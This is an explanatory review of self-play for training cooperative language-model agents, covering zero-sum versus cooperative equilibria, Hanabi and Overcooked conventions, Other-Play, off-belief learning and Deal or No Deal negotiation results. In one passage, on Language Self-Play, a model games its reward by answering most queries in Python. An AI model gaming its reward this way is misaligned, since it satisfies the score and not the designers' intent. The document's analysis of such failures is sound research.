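# Can self-play train cooperative language-model agents without human data?

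## What counts as self-play, cooperation and "no human data"?

Self-play trains an AI model by having copies of it play all the roles in a game and learn from the results. It became famous through board games such as Go, where programs trained this way overtook the best human players without studying human games. More recently, researchers have tried it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of what people ask of a language model involves working with somebody, whereas Go is competitive. Self-play's success in Go is well established, but it is much less clear whether it can make a language model better at cooperation, or whether people can still follow the model's language afterwards.

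### The training loop

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the problem in terms of an agent and an environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns a new observation, and a numerical reward scores what happened. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a whole game, averaged over the different ways the game might go. This requires a way to score the outcome, but nobody has to show the agent the right action.

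A language model's policy is a probability distribution over text. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), samples one, and repeats until the message is complete. A message such as "I'll take the two hats" is an action, just as placing a stone is in Go, and the reward may arrive only when the conversation ends.

In self-play, an agent plays a game with a copy of itself. The rules of the game give each copy a score, and an update makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. The improved model then plays both sides of the next game, and the cycle repeats. One of the simplest update methods, filtered behaviour cloning, fine-tunes the model to imitate its own high-scoring games.

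AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, is the familiar example of self-play without human data. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. As Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe in *AlphaGo Zero*, the new version skipped that step and began with completely random play. It played against itself, using a neural network combined with a search through possible continuations. Training then tuned the network to predict the moves and the eventual winner, and the tuned network went back into the search for another round. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it had also overtaken a stronger version, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

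Self-play without human data is easier in Go because the rules determine who won, so no person has to judge the result. Many language tasks, such as comforting a friend or planning a wedding, have no such rules, and training on them needs some kind of judge. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed self-play studies with language models and found them concentrated in domains where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. A program can also score a cooperative game that has a fixed scoring rule.

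The term "self-play" has also broadened. *Search Self-play* (2025) uses it for a single model that takes different roles, with outcomes computed from the game's rules, which is close to the original sense. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) extends it to counterparts that improve alongside the agent, and Yu's group also includes single models that write and grade their own exercises. The narrower sense, in which copies of one model play all the roles, is the one that matters for cooperation because it raises the problem of how the model will do with a partner that isn't a copy.

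### Zero-sum, mixed-motive and cooperative games

Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two friends play poker for the coins on the table. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carry a sofa up a staircase and either both succeed or both fail.

Mixed-motive games lie between these, with players whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of football, where teammates all want the team to win but each may also want to be the one who scores. The term comes from Thomas Schelling, who used it to describe the relation between the players, "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict", rather than a player's uncertainty about their own preferences. *Social diversity and social preferences in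 mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) quotes the passage.

A small change to the rewards can turn the same game from one type into another. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) does this with Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which two players talk about how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. If the first player's share is worth X to her and the second player's share is worth Y to him, her reward is X + λY and his is Y + λX. With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for their own share, and the game is mixed-motive ("semi-competitive" in the Deal or No Deal papers). With λ = 1, both receive X + Y, so the game is cooperative. With λ = −1, the rewards are X − Y and Y − X, which add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. The items and the language stay the same, so a difference in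 what the model learns can be traced to the reward.

The theoretical guarantees for self-play depend on which of these categories a game belongs to. In certain two-player zero-sum games, self-play provably leads to optimal play, given enough model capacity and computation, but that guarantee no longer holds when the agent must work with people. Mixed motives add further difficulties. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) names trust, deception and commitment, which don't arise in the same way when everyone shares one reward. A good score in a fully cooperative game is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well at Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and break promises, and vice versa.

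In the literature on training language models, "cooperation" can also mean a division of labour inside a training system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) has a category of multi-role cooperation, in which one role proposes a problem, another solves it and a third verifies the solution. Success at this doesn't necessarily show that the resulting model works well with a partner from outside the system.

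### Where human data can still enter

AlphaGo Zero started from a network that contained no information about Go, but developers pretrain every language model of practical interest on an enormous body of mostly human text before self-play starts. That text includes negotiations, apologies, arguments and advice on how to cooperate. When a study claims to have used no human data, it helps to check which sources of human data it excluded. The table orders these sources roughly by how close they are to the task.

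| Route | What people supply | Human data for the task itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Books, websites, conversations on every subject | No, though similar tasks may occur in it |
| Instruction tuning | General examples of requests and good responses | No |
| Judge model | Preferences between answers, which train a model that later gives the reward | Usually not, but human taste shapes the reward |
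| Human-written scenarios | Situations, roles and goals for the game | Only the set-up, no examples of play |
| Task demonstrations | Recorded games or dialogues | Yes |
| Human partners during training | Live play with the model | Yes |

Here, "without human data" means without task-specific human data, so training includes no human demonstrations of the task and no human dialogues for it. Studies that meet this standard can still differ a lot in the upper four rows, so each needs to be placed on the scale separately.

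A method called "data-free" may still rely heavily on human data, as *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows. In it, one model alternates between a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which answers them. The Challenger earns more reward when the Solver scores badly, so the game is competitive. Many related methods are also competitive, while others have a single model generate and grade its own work. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) fits the data-free methods into one Challenger–Solver scheme.

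Kuba's team removed the supply of training instructions. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and took the reward from a separate model trained on preference data. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following with GPT-4o as the judge, the self-play model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%. The model therefore performed almost as well without those instructions, but the experiment did not measure how much the tuned starting model and the reward model contributed. Kuba and colleagues accept that, where no checkable answer exists, the quality of the reward model limits how far the method can go.

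A judge can also mislead the training. With a different reward model, the Solver began to answer most queries in Python, even where code clearly didn't help. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward signal without doing what the designers wanted. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 annotated samples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could distract from quality. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a preference accuracy of only 0.36, which rose to 0.75 when it also received explicit criteria. So besides bringing in human preferences, a judge exposes a cooperative task to a risk of misleading rewards that a game with a mechanical score largely avoids.

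Human-written scenarios also matter. The same group had models invent 1,000 queries under each of several conditions and measured the variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct kinds of query in a set. Without examples, each model produced its own range of queries, which reflects its pretraining; DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. Prompts that drew on a pool of 175 seed tasks raised the score to 29.1. So 175 short tasks, with no demonstration of how to do them well in conversation, can change much of what a model practises on.

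The Deal or No Deal experiments sit fairly low on the scale. In their main runs, Liao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a general instruction-following model, the rules and the current state of the game but no example dialogues, and they calculated the reward from the game's scoring rules. People played with the models only after training, to test them. In a comparison run, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 300 games between humans, so that run belongs in the row for task demonstrations.

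No human games existed for the cooperative version, so GPT-4 generated the starting examples. These contain no human play of the task, but the learner is imitating a stronger model, so any gains from that step are hard to credit to self-play.

### Three tests of a cooperative agent

The self-play score is the average reward a model earns when it plays with a copy of itself. It takes little effort to measure, and successful training raises it directly. On a cooperative task, it is also the easiest result to overinterpret, because the copy shares all of the model's habits.

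Cross-play replaces the copy with a partner that the agent did not train with, which may be another program or a person. The score then depends on whether others share the agent's habits. Some of these habits are conventions, which are arbitrary ways of acting or signalling that work only if the partner shares them. One example, which Dafoe and colleagues mention, is the side of the road on which people drive. Two cars that had trained only with each other might both keep left and never collide. Either car could crash on a French motorway, where traffic keeps right, even though keeping left is not a mistake in itself.

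When the partners are people, the cross-play score is a human score, and it depends on both the model and the person. Before any self-play training, GPT-3.5 did far better in cooperative Deal or No Deal with people than with a copy of itself, because people could steer it around its errors, for instance by suggesting which items to propose. A high human score may therefore be partly due to patient human partners. The change in that score over training, measured with similar people, is better evidence about the model than the score itself.

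A high score does not guarantee legibility, which is how well people can read and understand what the model writes. Two copies of a model could come to use "hats" for books and "books" for hats, and still divide the items perfectly in grammatical English, but a human partner would misunderstand them. This would be language drift, a trained model's departure from human usage in grammar, word meaning or use in context. An agent can also be legible but cooperate poorly. It may write flawless English but always wait for the other side to make the first offer, and so do badly with any partner who also waits.

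Legibility applies both to the messages a model sends its partner and to its chain of thought, the text it writes for itself before it answers or acts. The partner must understand the messages for the game to succeed, at least when the partner is human. No partner needs to read the chain of thought, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that people can follow it.

Researchers often try to keep a trained model's language close to a reference model's with a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, they sample text from the trained model, divide the probability that model gave the text by the probability the reference model gives it, and average the logarithm of this ratio. If the two models agree everywhere, the result is zero. If training moves a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" from an even split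 to 90% "yes", the divergence of the new model from the old is about 0.37, while the divergence of the old from the new is about 0.51. A paper that reports a KL value should therefore make clear which order it used.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty is subtracted from the reward, so the model benefits from moving away from the reference policy, or anchor, only where the score rises by more than the penalty. Language Self-Play uses the penalty this way, and also to keep the Challenger from producing meaningless strings that happen to defeat the Solver. But the penalty measures only a distance between probabilities. Swapping the meanings of two common nouns could increase it very little and still ruin the conversation for anyone who didn't know about the swap.

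## Why does self-play have guarantees in zero-sum games but not in cooperative ones?

AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against an older program, a perfect cross-play score. A cooperative agent can score perfectly with a copy of itself but fail with almost any other partner. The results differ because an equilibrium guarantees different things in zero-sum and cooperative games.

### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe in a zero-sum game

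A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when she plays x and her opponent plays y. He wins −u(x, y) on average, so she tries to maximize u and he tries to minimize it.

Suppose the game has two equilibria, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the players mix them up, so that she plays x₁ and he plays y₂. In the first equilibrium he cannot lower u by switching from y₁ to y₂, so u(x₁, y₂) is at least u(x₁, y₁). In the second she cannot raise u by switching from x₂ to x₁, so u(x₁, y₂) is at most u(x₂, y₂). This gives

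u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂).

The other mixture, (x₂, y₁), gives the same chain of inequalities in the opposite direction, so all four numbers are equal. This shared number is the value of the game, v.

The mixtures are equilibria too, because he can't push her winnings below v when she plays x₁, and she can't raise them above v when he plays y₂. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable, so two programs can train separately, settle on different equilibria, and each earn what it would have earned against a copy of itself. x₁ also earns at least v against every opponent, including one who plays badly or strangely. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anybody, even someone who always plays rock. A safe strategy therefore isn't always the most profitable one against a weak opponent.

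### When self-play finds an equilibrium

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) notes that self-play finds a Nash equilibrium if it converges. But it doesn't always converge. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps switching to the best reply against its latest version will go from rock to paper to scissors and back, so it never improves even though each version beats the one before.

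Training against past versions as well as the latest one can stop this cycling. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, if each side keeps choosing the best reply to the average of the other's past play, both sides' averages approach an equilibrium. The latest version on its own may still be easy to beat.

Neural networks find only approximate best replies, and they learn little about positions that seldom come up in training. In an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, each strategy still falls at most 2ε short of the game's value against any opponent. Nobody can calculate ε in a game as large as Go, because that would take a perfect opponent. With more than two players, as in Diplomacy, the argument fails even if the winnings add up to zero, since one player's loss may benefit any of several others.

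### Two objectives for a cooperative agent

In a cooperative game, let J(π, ρ) be the average shared reward when the agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy ρ. Self-play maximizes J(π, π), but a user wants the policy that maximizes the average of J(π, ρ) over the partners the agent will meet.

Self-play can still reach an equilibrium in a cooperative game, but that equilibrium doesn't guarantee the agent a minimum score with other partners. In a zero-sum game it does, because an opponent who can't gain by switching strategies can't lower the agent's score either. In a cooperative game, if π is in equilibrium with its own copy, no partner can raise the shared reward by playing differently, so J(π, ρ) is at most J(π, π) for every ρ. This means the self-play score is the most π can get with any partner.

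*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small decision trees. In the zero-sum tree, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent chooses the branch worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

Equilibria in cooperative games aren't interchangeable. Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria on the road, but some drivers keeping left while others keep right is not. The cooperative objective therefore depends on who the partners are. Research on zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first, usually assumes that the partners come from separate training runs of the same method. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy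 Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the partners come from different methods. If the partners are people, recorded human games are the obvious way to learn how they behave, and a method that doesn't use such records has to make assumptions about that behavior instead.

### The lever game

Hu's team reduced the problem to a one-move game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, each gets its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

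Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1.0. All nine work equally well with a copy, so chance early in training decides which one the agent learns. Two independently trained agents then match about one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would match every time if both chose the 0.9 lever, but self-play never settles there because two copies can always do better with another lever. In 30 training runs by Hu and colleagues, self-play agents scored 1.0 with themselves but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

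More training would not help, because the agents already maximize J(π, π). Reaching 0.9 requires a different objective.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They have to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can use a limited supply of hints to point out a colour or a number in their partner's hand. A hint also carries any extra meaning the players have agreed on, so many conventions are possible.

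Hu's group trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Overcooked, which has no hints, gives similar evidence from play with people. Two cooks put onions into a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward. Carroll's team compared an agent that had practised with a model of human play against agents trained by ordinary self-play and by population-based training, in which a group of agents learn together. They built the human model from about half of the roughly 16 human games they recorded in each kitchen, so this agent used task-specific human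 data. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, and each person played with only one kind of agent.

The agent trained with human data scored significantly higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). It led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two in the rest. The gap was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, it moved as if everyone would circulate in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

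Self-play doesn't fail this badly in every cooperative game. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports a domain in which a standard algorithm, with no special measures, coped with new teammates about as well as a scheme that rotated partners during training. Carroll's team had wondered whether training a single agent across many kitchens would force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Jha and colleagues later trained a self-play agent on many generated environments, which improved its cooperation with unfamiliar partners. How much the self-play score overstates an agent's ability to work with new partners therefore depends on how many incompatible solutions the game has and whether training is varied enough to keep the agent from memorizing one of them.

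### Other-Play

Other-Play, the remedy that Hu's team proposed, trains the agent with a copy of itself that has a randomly relabelled view of the game, rather than with an exact copy. The relabellings are symmetries, so swapping the names doesn't change the rules or rewards. The agent maximizes the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all such relabellings φ.

In the lever game, the nine levers that pay 1.0 are interchangeable. An agent can no longer count on its copy to choose the same one, because the relabelling may have moved it. If the agent picks the 0.9 lever with probability p, its average reward is

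0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

The first term covers cases where both choose the 0.9 lever, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same one of the other nine. The total is highest at p = 1, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways to reorder the five colours. Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed at about 24. Training the agent to predict whether each card was playable, without Other-Play, gave a cross-play score of 17.65, and combining the two methods gave 22.07. So Other-Play accounted for only part of the improvement, and the prediction task was specific to Hanabi.

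Hu's team also tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so that neither agent got luckier cards. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play agent, and did better on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

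The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 points when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. An agent can therefore score well in cross-play with other programs and still play poorly with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) gives the same warning, based on earlier Hanabi research.

Other-Play needs to know the game's symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) tries to learn them from play instead. Other-Play also removes only conventions that depend on a symmetry. One Other-Play agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are reordered.

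The partner also has to be trained with the same method. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent would get nothing with a self-play agent, which never chooses the 0.9 lever. Small differences in the code seem not to matter, though. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 implementations of Other-Play in a game called Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from the others. The paper tested only one game, and every implementation followed the same recipe.

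Natural language makes it hard to choose the symmetries. In a negotiation where messages don't directly affect payoffs, the rules don't distinguish between a conversation in English and one in which everyone has consistently swapped the words. If the designer counts all such swaps as symmetries, a partner's words could mean anything, so an agent gains nothing by listening. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes Other-Play agents that end up in this position, with no signal to coordinate on. If the designer leaves the swaps out, Other-Play does nothing to keep words at their ordinary meanings. People solve the problem with labels they already share, as when two friends who have lost each other in New York both head for a famous landmark. Hu's team deliberately excluded such labels from their zero-shot problem.

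### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning goes after the conventions that Other-Play leaves in place. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, and to plan its future actions on the assumption that both players will follow the new policy, π₁. If τ is what the agent has seen so far, it values its situation as

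V(τ) = the average of V^π₁(h) over the full histories h that π₀ could have produced, given τ.

In the simplest version, π₀ picks actions at random. Random actions give no information about what the player knows, so the agent can learn only from what the rules reveal. If a partner hints that a card is green, the agent concludes only that the card is green, not that it is safe to play.

In a toy game that shows the effect, Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Self-play agents used the light, but half the runs took "on" to mean dog and half took it to mean cat, so pairs from different runs scored either +10 or −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier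 and scored 5 with every partner trained the same way.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separately trained agents should therefore learn the same policy and play together as well as copies do. The process can also be repeated with π₁ in place of π₀. The agent then begins to draw inferences from what a sensible partner would do, and these inferences should be the same in every run. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The colour-hint bot mostly gives colour hints, and the human-imitation bot learned from games people played online.

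| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With colour-hint bot | With human-imitation bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents had different networks, so that row isn't exactly comparable. At level 1, agents scored almost 21 points without any conventions. Further levels added about three points both in self-play and with the human-imitation bot. Other-Play agents did well with each other but badly with the colour-hint bot, because they had all learned to communicate with numbers. This experiment had no human players, and the human-imitation bot is only a substitute for them.

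The uniqueness result holds for games in which players take turns. Designers can convert a game with simultaneous moves by ordering the moves, but the order may affect the policy. The agent also needs an accurate model of what might have happened out of its sight. In Hanabi, this means predicting its own five cards from a known deck.

Conversation causes a more basic difficulty. Hanabi's rules force every hint to be true, but no rule connects a message such as "I don't care about the hats" to the facts. Like the light in the toy game, the message also has no direct effect on the score. With a random π₀, an off-belief agent would ignore what its partner said. The uniqueness proof allows any starting policy, so training could instead start from one that already speaks as people do, such as a pretrained language model, which would give the words some meaning. But the agent would then have to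 infer a partner's private wishes from open-ended text, which is much harder than predicting five cards.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, went back to Overcooked with the simplest of the three ideas, practising with many different partners. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that the agents could arrive at different conventions. They kept three versions of each: one from before any training, one from when it had reached half its final score, and one from the end. A new agent then learned to work with all 96. These partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

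In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens. They played with agents from every training method and received $0.10 for each dish served. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. The comparison agents had trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play, as in Carroll's study.

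Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups. Its lead was 12.3 standard errors of the difference over self-play and 7.8 over the agent with human data (p < 0.001 for both). People also preferred it to each alternative, though their preference over the agent with human data was slight (p = 0.047). It divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

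Carroll's team thought it unlikely that human data helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations. The later result makes that explanation more plausible. However, the rival agent learned from a model built on half of only five recorded games per kitchen, so the experiment doesn't show that varied partners are more useful than a large supply of human data.

In tests with a model of human play, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game when its practice partners had included unfinished ones, but only 4.7 when all of them were fully trained. Increasing the number of self-play agents from four to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 soups to 10.6, and using 128 added little more. Strouse and colleagues chose 32 after these tests, so recorded human games influenced one design choice through the model of human play, although the agent never trained on those games.

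Fictitious Co-Play assumes that the pool contains partners similar enough to the people the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case where this assumption fails. In a kitchen where tomato soup takes more steps than onion soup, every self-play partner learns to cook onions. A person who dislikes onions may reasonably cook only tomatoes, and the agent spoils the soup because it has never trained with such a partner. More random seeds won't fix this, because every partner in the pool maximizes the same reward. Strouse's team acknowledge that the method depends on a known, fixed reward, and add that more complex games may need an unrealistically large pool.

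The pool of partners is even harder to fill for language agents. Agents that learned to talk from scratch would each invent their own code, and practicing with many such codes wouldn't teach an agent English. Partners that all start from one pretrained model would speak English but share that model's habits, so different random seeds might add little variety. Early checkpoints also work less well as partners. An untrained network that moves aimlessly in a kitchen game is a passable substitute for a hesitant person, but an untrained language model produces random tokens, which no human beginner does.

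## Does self-play improve a language model at a cooperative negotiation task?

Liao and colleagues used self-play to train GPT-3.5 in Deal or No Deal, separately under a cooperative, a mixed-motive and a zero-sum reward. Under the cooperative reward, the model's average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy of itself and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The gain with people is surprising because the Hanabi and Overcooked results suggest that a language model trained only with its own copy will pick up habits that no human partner shares. Under the zero-sum reward, the only one of the three for which self-play has theoretical guarantees, the trained model failed to reach a deal in about 95% of its games with people.

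### How the game works

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues introduced the game in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) and recorded 5,808 conversations between people playing it. The players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and neither knows how much each item is worth to the other. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and they can't both get all 10 points.

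In the version Liao's team used, the players first talk freely. Either player can end the conversation at any point by submitting a private proposal that lists the items they want. The other player must then submit a proposal too, without further discussion. If the two proposals add up exactly to the pool, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise, both score zero.

Suppose the pool contains one book, two hats and three balls. Ana values a book at 4 points, a hat at 3 and a ball at 0, while Ben values them at 1, 0 and 3. The hats should go to Ana and the balls to Ben, which leaves only the book to settle. The table shows each player's reward, X + λY for Ana and Y + λX for Ben, where X is the value of Ana's items to her and Y is the value of Ben's items to him.

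| Outcome | Cooperative (λ = 1) | Mixed-motive (λ = 0) | Zero-sum (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the book | 19 and 19 | 10 and 9 | +1 and −1 |
| Ben gets the book | 16 and 16 | 6 and 10 | −4 and +4 |
| No deal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the cooperative game, both players want Ana to have the book, so they only need to find out each other's values and write matching proposals. In the mixed-motive game, each player wants the book but would rather lose it than have no deal. In the zero-sum game, each of these deals leaves one player below zero, and that player would do better to submit a proposal that doesn't match, which gives both players zero. Since either player can do this, neither can expect to win anything from a perfect opponent.

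The highest possible total in any cooperative game is 19, but many games have a lower maximum. Averaged over all games, the maximum score is 15 per player in the cooperative version and 7.5 in the mixed-motive version.

### Ten rounds of filtered behaviour cloning

Liao's team chose GPT-3.5 because it was the most capable model the public could fine-tune at the time. They left example games out of the prompt because in early tests the model copied the negotiation style of the examples. For instance, after seeing players reveal their exact values, it always revealed its own, even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

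In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, which produced 1,000 records, one from each player's side of each game. A program kept the records with above-average rewards, and the model was fine-tuned to imitate them. The fine-tuned model then played the next round's games. The process ran for up to ten rounds.

This method, filtered behaviour cloning, trains the model to imitate everything it wrote in a successful game, including pointless remarks, without identifying which message earned the points. Bad habits fade only if they appear less often in the games that pass the filter than in those that don't.

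At first the filter removed failed negotiations but passed almost any deal, because the average reward was below one point. The untrained model reached a deal with itself in 6.8% of games, or about 34 out of 500, so the first round of training used at most about 70 records. The standard rose with the average reward, so by the later cooperative rounds a record had to end in a fairly good deal to pass. Both players' records always pass or fail together in the cooperative game, whereas in the mixed-motive game the filter can keep the record of the player who got the better share and drop the other one.

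The method only works if the model already succeeds occasionally. In preliminary tests, two openly available models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, had too few nonzero scores to improve in the first round. Models trained at OpenAI's default learning rate also failed to improve, and their output quality fell sharply, so the main runs used a rate four times as high. The results therefore come from a single model, with settings the team adjusted until training worked.

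GPT-3.5's poor initial performance was probably not due to the prompt. Liao and colleagues wrote ten alternative prompts and ran 100 games with each. The prompts' average cooperative scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.17.

To test whether the gains carried over to people, the study invited 60 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers played 1,175 games with the untrained model and with models from every other round of training. If the games were split evenly across the six models and two versions of the game, each average score would be based on about 98 games. Workers earned a bonus for each point. Each could play up to 40 games, so some had time to get used to the models' habits.

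### Scores with a copy and with people

| Game and partner | Before training | After self-play | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 15 |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 15 |
| Mixed-motive, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Mixed-motive, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 7.5 |

For comparison, Liao's team had GPT-4 play a small number of games with itself, without any training on the task. It averaged 8.8 in the cooperative version and 4.3 in the mixed-motive version, so GPT-3.5 went from far below GPT-4 to well above it.

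The cooperative model's best score with people was only half a point below its score with a copy of itself. In Hanabi, the SAD agents lost most of their points when they changed partners. Liao and colleagues offer three possible reasons why their model did better, none of which the experiment tests. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt closely to itself, or better language models may be less vulnerable to the problem. A pretrained model may also behave more like a population of partners than a single one, because it learned from text by many people.

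The model's later results with people support the first explanation. Its cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. By the end, the model reached a deal in 91.0% of games with a copy but in only 64.0% of games with people. Even if every deal with people had been the best available, a 64% agreement rate would normally limit the average score to about 9.6, so the final model was probably at least two points worse with people than the earlier model that scored 11.6.

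The model never trained on the games with people, but the reported peak still depends on human data because choosing the best round required those games. A developer who saw only self-play scores would have had little reason to stop early and could easily have released a model that was worse for people to play with.

### More deals or better deals?

A model can raise its average score by reaching more deals or by making each deal worth more. A game without a deal scores zero, so dividing the average score by the agreement rate gives the average score per deal, which separates the two effects.

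In cooperative self-play, the average deal was worth about 10.3 points before training (an average score of 0.7 divided by an agreement rate of 6.8%) and about 13.3 afterwards (12.1 divided by 91.0%). At 10.3 points per deal, the higher agreement rate alone would have raised the average score to 9.4, so about three quarters of the gain came from reaching more deals and the rest from better ones. In mixed-motive self-play, deals were worth about 5.9 points before training and 6.0 afterwards, so nearly all of the gain came from reaching more deals.

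The starting values are rough because the scores were so low. A mixed-motive score reported as 0.4 could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, which puts the average deal before training between 5.1 and 6.6 points. In mixed-motive self-play, Liao and colleagues found a correlation between training round and score of 0.44 across all games and 0.34 across games that ended in a deal, so deals may have improved more than the averages suggest. They still attribute almost all of the improvement to completed games and found no sign that the model had learned negotiation tactics.

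The same calculation doesn't work for cooperative games with people, because the score of 11.6 and the agreement rate of 64.0% come from different rounds. But Liao's team also measured the percentage of all games, including those without a deal, that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other division would give one player more without giving the other less.

| Game and partner | Deals before | Deals after | Pareto-optimal before | Pareto-optimal after |
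|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with a copy | 6.8% | 91.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| Cooperative, with people | 32.7% | 64.0% | 16.3% | 38.0% |
| Mixed-motive, with a copy | 6.8% | 96.4% | 2.2% | 46.0% |
| Mixed-motive, with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 8.9% | 49.0% |

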